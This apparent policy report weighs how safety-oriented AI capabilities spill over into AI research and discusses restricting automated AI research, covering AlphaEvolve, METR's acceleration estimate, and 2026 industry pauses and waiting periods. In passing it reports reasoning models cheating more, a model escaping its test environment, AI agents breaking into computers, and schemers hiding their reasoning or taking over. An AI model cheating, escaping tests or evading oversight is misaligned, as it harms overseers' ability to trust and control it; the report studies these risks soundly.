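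One reply is that companies have made the easy improvements in coding but not in philosophy. That resolves the contradiction only if coding and philosophy have little in common. Supporters also expect the overlap with scheming to be limited, since a schemer needs other abilities, such as reasoning without leaving readable evidence. This is plausible, but it doesn't address how much an improvement in philosophical reasoning would help an honest system build more powerful AI.

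### What carries over from one subject to another

Experiments on language models suggest that the overlap could be large. Training models on logic problems can also improve their results on unrelated mathematics tests. Step-by-step prompting helped with many subjects and then led to reasoning models. The critic therefore warns that even a modest way of improving a model's philosophical answers could have much wider uses.

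The filtering experiments also suggest that good philosophical reasoning would probably be hard to separate from a model's other abilities. Moonshot's Kimi model kept most of its cyberattack skill without cyber material in its training data, while O'Brien and colleagues' models lost much of their knowledge of hazardous biology. Good philosophical reasoning seems more like the skill of finding a flaw in a program than like knowledge of biological facts.

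Bad habits can also spread from one kind of task to another. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested cheated more often than their predecessors, even in situations unrelated to coding. Anyone who trains AI on forecasting or strategy games should therefore check whether it has become less honest as well as more skilful.

None of these experiments trained a model on philosophy and then measured its skill at AI research, so they can't settle the dispute. The critic says there would be reason to reconsider if a language model clearly improved at a narrow ability without yielding a method that others could reuse elsewhere.

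Greenblatt and Stastny themselves expect a lot of transfer between subjects by the time AI is nearly good enough to defer to. They would look for subjects that are easy to score, such as forecasting, and train on the ones that most improve the judgement needed for safety research. It would be surprising if training on forecasting improved safety research a lot but did nothing for AI research.

Researchers could train a copy of a model on conceptual problems, then measure how much better it does than the original at safety research and at ordinary AI research. If ordinary AI research gained 30 days of progress for every 100 that safety research gained, spillover would be about 30%. The tests would have to use realistic research tasks, and a technique that looks specialised in one model might have broader effects when somebody adapts it. Even so, a rough measurement would be much better than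 the guesses both sides now rely on.

### How trust changes the permitted spillover

In the model at the start of this report, a project helps if its spillover *s* is less than *g* / (*g* + *t*), where *g* is the value of an extra day's lead for the protection and *t* is the harm from having one day less before the danger. For AI that does safety research or gives strategic advice, *g* depends on whether people can trust the AI.

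Let *q* be the probability that the system is trustworthy. A day's lead is worth *g* if it is, and does harm *h* if it isn't. The expected worth of a day's lead is then:

*G* = *q* × *g* − (1 − *q*) × *h*

and the project helps if *s* < *G* / (*G* + *t*), provided *G* is above zero. The table uses invented values, with *g* and *t* both equal to 1.

| Chance that the system is trustworthy | Most spillover allowed if an untrustworthy system is useless (*h* = 0) | Most spillover allowed if it does as much harm as a trustworthy one does good (*h* = 1) |
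|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 44% |
| 75% | 43% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | none |

With spillover of 30% and *h* equal to 1, the system needs at least a 71% chance of being trustworthy. This quantifies Dai's warning and supports the critic's preference for working on trustworthiness first. Better honesty tests also help, because people can decline to use a system that fails the tests, which reduces *h*. If an untrustworthy system could do far more harm than a trustworthy one could do good, as Greenblatt and Stastny's discussion of takeover implies, even 71% would be much too low.

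The tools on Forethought's list differ a lot by this measure. Negotiation and treaty verification seem the most promising. Forethought thinks negotiation tools are peripheral to AI progress and would mainly affect its speed by attracting investment, which would speed it up, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which would slow it down. Negotiation tools could have considerable near-term benefits, since businesses and governments negotiate constantly. The direct risk is that a small group uses them to gain power, so it matters who can use them.

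Forecasting tools also have a clear near-term benefit, such as helping a health service decide how many vaccines to order. How much they speed up other AI depends on how people build them. Collecting good questions, publishing track records and making the forecasts easy for officials to use should have little effect, but training a general-purpose model to have better judgement about everything could have a large one.

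Philosophical reasoning, strategic competence and automated safety research offer less to ordinary customers and probably have more spillover. They may also have the largest counterfactual effect, if companies do neglect them. Forethought accepts that automating research in one area may help automate it in another. It says people should count any resulting loss of time against this work, but doesn't estimate how large the loss would be.

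For now, a funder could pay for negotiation, verification and forecasting tools, and for research on whether AI is honest, without taking on much of this risk. Projects to improve conceptual reasoning need more caution. The critic suggests that researchers invite others to look for flaws in their plans and decide in advance what they will do if they discover something dangerous. Before publishing a training method, they could use a small model to compare how much the method helps safety research and ordinary AI research, and keep it private if ordinary AI research gains nearly as much.

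## Automated AI research as the capability to hold back

Improving AI's philosophical or strategic reasoning may also speed up ordinary AI research. Some people would therefore have governments restrict AI that does AI research instead, and leave companies free to develop almost everything else. This looks easier than sorting every capability into good and bad, since governments would only have to separate one capability from the rest.

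### How a feedback loop uses up time

Until recently, the speed of AI research depended on how fast people could think of ideas, write code and run experiments. As AI takes over more of this work, each new model can help its developers build the next one sooner. In full *recursive self-improvement*, a model would build its successor without human involvement.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that people need 12 months to build a new generation of AI, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The second generation takes 6 months, the third takes 3 and the fourth takes 6 weeks. However many generations follow, they all arrive within 24 months of the start. If a government took 21 months to pass a law, it would finish just as the third generation arrived, and all later generations would arrive within the next 3 months. If AI didn't speed up research, the second generation would still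 be 3 months away.

The loop is much weaker if some of the work can't go faster. If a training run takes 3 of the original 12 months and better ideas can't shorten it, the first three generations take 12, 7.5 and about 5 months, and no later generation takes less than 3. Progress can then speed up at most fourfold, which is still alarming but leaves governments some time to react.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* calls the ability to do AI research the most worrying capability because of this loop. If AI lacked this ability, developers would move more slowly from AI that is easy to control to superintelligence that might be very hard to control. Society would have more time to take other precautions and deal with other rapid changes, and a company or country with a small lead would find it harder to turn that lead into a decisive advantage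 over its rivals.

Holding back automated AI research would not address every danger. AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, while people were still directing AI research, and slower progress afterwards would not prevent attacks that existing models can already carry out.

### A monopoly on some training runs

Most proposals for an international AI project would give it control over all the largest training runs. Forethought's note argues that this would block the most helpful AI along with the most dangerous. The note was a work in progress that its author did not plan to take further, but it sets out the narrower alternative clearly.

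The project would have a monopoly only on training runs that use more than a set amount of computing and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine learning research, machine learning engineering or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. A company could still train a very large model to screen for cancer. Governments would also subsidise the most helpful capabilities, such as forecasting.

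Forethought describes two ways to run this. Under the first, companies would need a permit for every training run above the computing threshold, and would get it only if the project trusts them, they accept oversight and they agree not to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Under the second, companies would need no permit, but it would be illegal to train a model above the threshold that meaningfully improves that automation. Forethought considers permits more restrictive and the prohibition alone riskier.

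Forethought argues that governments could enforce the rule because only a handful of companies could afford large training runs, so inspectors could watch each company closely. They could test a model's abilities at regular intervals during training or work inside the company. Cheating would probably fail because an employee might report it, and the penalties could include a ban on training or even prison. A company that obeyed could still make large profits from other kinds of AI. Forethought adds that the law doesn't need an exact list of forbidden capabilities, just as governments can prosecute financial fraud without specifying every form it might take.

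The comparison with fraud works better for deliberate evasion than for accidents. A company might train a model only to write better business software and find that it is also good at AI research. Regular tests during training could catch this, so permits seem much safer than a prohibition that applies after the fact. Forethought is probably also too optimistic about the profits. Coding models are among the most valuable AI products, so companies would have a strong incentive to make them as close to the forbidden kind as inspectors would allow.

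Forethought claims four advantages over a blanket ban:

- Better forecasts and policy advice would help officials keep up with rapid change.
- Companies would find the plan easier to accept, because they could still do advanced research and profit from it.
- Countries outside the project would have less reason to race, since they would share in many of AI's benefits and have more to lose from a conflict.
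- Some capabilities do good even in a rival's hands, such as AI that finds treaties both sides would want.

Forethought concedes that the rule might miss a dangerous capability, and that somebody might turn a permitted model into a forbidden one by training it further. It thinks a slightly higher risk from dangerous capabilities could be worth accepting for the sake of the helpful ones, but it allows that the two problems might prove too difficult. One reader doubted that anyone could draw a bright line around AI that does AI research.

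### AlphaEvolve on both sides of the line

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a good test of that doubt. It is a more general relative of AlphaTensor, DeepMind's program for matrix multiplication. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's method to natural selection.

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple program that solves it badly, and writes an *evaluator*, which gives any proposed program a score.
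2. A language model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes changed versions of them.
3. The system runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it. The best ones that work go into the collection, and the cycle starts again.

AlphaEvolve can also keep separate populations of programs, or preserve programs that differ in length and complexity, so the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. If the task were to assign jobs to computers, the evaluator could simulate a day's work and measure how much computing power went unused.

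AlphaEvolve has helped produce mathematical results that pose no danger. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needed. Other researchers used it to prove new results about how hard it is to approximate the answers to certain problems, including the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

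DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. AlphaEvolve also sped up one calculation enough to cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write programs, the faster training was a small case of AI speeding up its own development.

A 1% cut saves one day in a 100-day training run, and it would take 69 such cuts, one after another, to halve the training time. People also still do much of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery spent many months working out what to ask for, because they often discovered the real constraints only after seeing the first results. AlphaEvolve is therefore far from automating research as a whole, and its savings are not evidence of an explosion.

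AlphaEvolve shows how hard it would be to separate automated AI research from other uses. The same cycle improves a mathematical construction or Gemini's training, depending on the problem and evaluator a person supplies. Some uses are hard to classify even when the problem and evaluator are known. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to a kind of encryption that lets a computer work on private data without decrypting it, which could protect medical records. The code runs on TPUs, the chips Google also uses to train AI, so some of what engineers learn about writing fast code for them could help with training.

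Forethought's rule wouldn't clearly cover AlphaEvolve. Google built it by connecting existing language models to an evaluator, which doesn't require a giant training run. An inspector could try to restrict the underlying Gemini model, but Google also trained that model for assistants, schoolwork and ordinary programming. Other developers soon released open-source systems that work similarly, so someone with a permitted model could add the forbidden ability without further training.

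### How much AI speeds up AI companies

Coding assistants raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Anthropic sells its Claude models to programmers and also uses them to build new Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's employees went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. By the company's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its systems in May 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* repeats Anthropic's figure that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier.

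Anthropic also tries to measure Claude's role in research more directly. It said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. People supervised the work Claude led.

None of these numbers measures how much sooner the next model will arrive. A team can write eight times as much code and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments or choosing between ideas. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between coding activity and software releases.

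Better evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's unpublished results, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause this. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

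The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. The gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason to distrust individual impressions of how fast AI research is going.

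Even the factor of 2 is uncertain, and METR thinks it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier years may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, progress could speed up further as AI automates more kinds of research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop this in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

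This evidence suggests a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI, but the loop still depends mostly on people. METR found that Anthropic's research advances mainly with AI assistance, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

That makes it hard to decide where to draw the line. A ban on AI that "meaningfully" automates machine learning engineering would arguably already cover the leading coding assistants, which millions of programmers use for ordinary work. If governments instead forbid only AI that can do the whole job alone, they may have little warning before somebody builds it, and by then many of the improvements that made it possible would already be on sale.

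### Requests and pauses in 2026

Before METR's assessment, people inside the AI companies had already started asking for some way to slow the loop. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signatories included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several founders of Anthropic, and OpenAI endorsed the request as a company.

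The pauses that followed were reactions to security failures and covered much more than automated research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and moved resources to safety after a model escaped its test environment. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning meant for products, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again.

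Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for something broader and more lasting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that two things had convinced him to slow down: AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said this didn't mean halting training. He thought that a similar slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

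Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, contains the proposal closest to Forethought's. It outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety requirements that rise with a model's abilities. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

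Anthropic adopted a shorter version itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on the capabilities of future models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety research is exempt. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller experiments are continuing and will make up for part of the delay, and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

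OpenAI published its own plan a few hours later. OpenAI wants limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards before a company passes each threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

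| Step | What it limits or would limit |
|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Automated research, once governments have the tools |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Frontier training, and evaluation in September |
| Anthropic's pause, August | Some riskier reinforcement learning |
| Amodei's first essay, September | The pace of all frontier progress |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Automated research on capabilities |
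| Anthropic's delay until January | One frontier training run |
| Anthropic's release pause, November | Deployment to the public |
| OpenAI's proposed thresholds, November | The abilities of all frontier models |

Pausing releases does almost nothing about the feedback loop. METR's evidence of acceleration came partly from unreleased models that Anthropic was using internally. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026). Withholding a model would protect people from misuse, but the company could keep using it to build a better one.

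The waiting period deals with the loop more directly. The company's older models can keep doing research during the wait, so the cost depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast, then a wait of *w* days delays later models by:

*w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
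| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12.6 days | 81 days |

Anthropic's current rule therefore probably slows progress very little. It would slow progress more if a model suddenly made research much faster, which is when people would most need time to study the model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the calculation supports the comparison.

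The waiting period also avoids part of the problem with AlphaEvolve and coding assistants, because it restricts how a company uses a model and doesn't require a model that can't do AI research. Customers could use the same model for ordinary programming from the first day. The exemption for safety research brings back some of the problem, since better tools for safety research often help with other AI research too. Still, an evaluator could more easily check which projects used a model than decide which abilities it has.

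### Competition, inspection and delayed cures

Competition is the most common objection. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to prisoners who would all do better by cooperating but each have a reason not to. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to slow down. Governments are in a similar position. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September plan because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's leader called it a "Cold War playbook".

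Amodei replies that a law would bind every American company, and that stricter controls on chip exports would preserve the country's lead over China. He says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A 90-day wait would fit within that lead, especially since it would shorten the lead by much less than 90 days when each model is only a little better than the last. This is a good answer to the claim that any restraint means losing to China, but the chip controls make the last part of his September plan harder. China has little reason to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to cut off its supply of chips, and a wait that only American companies observe would stop working if China caught up.

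Other critics think the plan is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", which he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed in a bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who follows AI policy, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this. Amodei also doesn't say whether he would want a pause that included every country. The critics have a point, because a waiting period slows a dangerous process without settling whether anyone should complete it.

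Verification is a problem for all of these plans. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't said who would check its thresholds or what would happen to a company that ignored them. Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious weakness for a limit on AI research, because a company could make its models much better at research without changing their perplexity.

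Evaluators inside companies are a more promising answer, and METR's assessment gives an idea of what they could do. METR saw evidence unavailable to outsiders and reached a conclusion that Anthropic's critics could use against the company. But Anthropic cut from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. The redactions are reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of holding the capability back, but they mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz adds that evaluators have not had the full employee-level access that the companies promised. A government agency could require that access and keep the evidence secret, so the difficulty looks more political than technical.

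A computing threshold also becomes less effective as research makes training more efficient. A company can then build the same model with less computing, so a model that once required a permit will eventually fall below the threshold. Regulators would have to keep lowering it, which would bring more companies under the rules and make the close supervision in Forethought's plan harder.

The remaining objection is that people will die because of the delay. Amodei takes this seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so if progress slowed by a year or two, some patients could die before a treatment arrives. Forethought answers that medical AI could continue under a narrow restriction. This is convincing for systems like AlphaFold, whose benefits depend more on laboratories and clinical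 trials than on the next general-purpose model. It is less convincing for cures that would come from much more capable general AI, because limiting automated research would delay those cures as much as it delays the dangers.

Some people also worry about the regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could shut it down. He also suspects that large companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. The worry about regulators applies even more strongly to Forethought's project, because it would own the capability that Forethought thinks could give someone a decisive advantage. A waiting period is safer in this respect because it gives no single organisation the sole right to automate AI research.

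### The most general spillover

Automated AI research has a modest direct benefit in the near term. AI companies can develop models faster and more cheaply, but everyone else has to wait for the better models it produces. Its direct risk is that people could lose control of systems that design and train their successors, because a fault missed in one generation could pass to the next. That risk is still fairly low when people direct the work, but would rise as they stop checking it.

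Automated AI research has a wider spillover than any other capability considered so far, since its whole purpose is to improve AI. If automation made research twice as fast, automating it one day sooner would bring every later danger forward by about half a day, by the same formula as for the waiting period. If it made research ten times as fast, every later danger would come nine-tenths of a day sooner. Protective capabilities would also arrive sooner, but laws, treaties and hospital repairs wouldn't. A defence that would have come 100 days before a threat would come only 10 days before it if AI research went ten times as fast, leaving little time to put the defence into use.

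The effect of holding back depends almost entirely on who does it. A company that slows down alone may change little if its rivals are only a few months behind, although Anthropic also moved staff from capabilities to safety, which helps even if no other company does the same. A law covering every leading American company would make a much larger difference. The best such law would probably restrict how AI companies use new models internally, starting with short waits that regulators could lengthen if measurements like METR's showed research speeding up. A ban on training models that can do AI research would now come too late for coding assistants, and nobody has shown how to write one without also restricting other programming.
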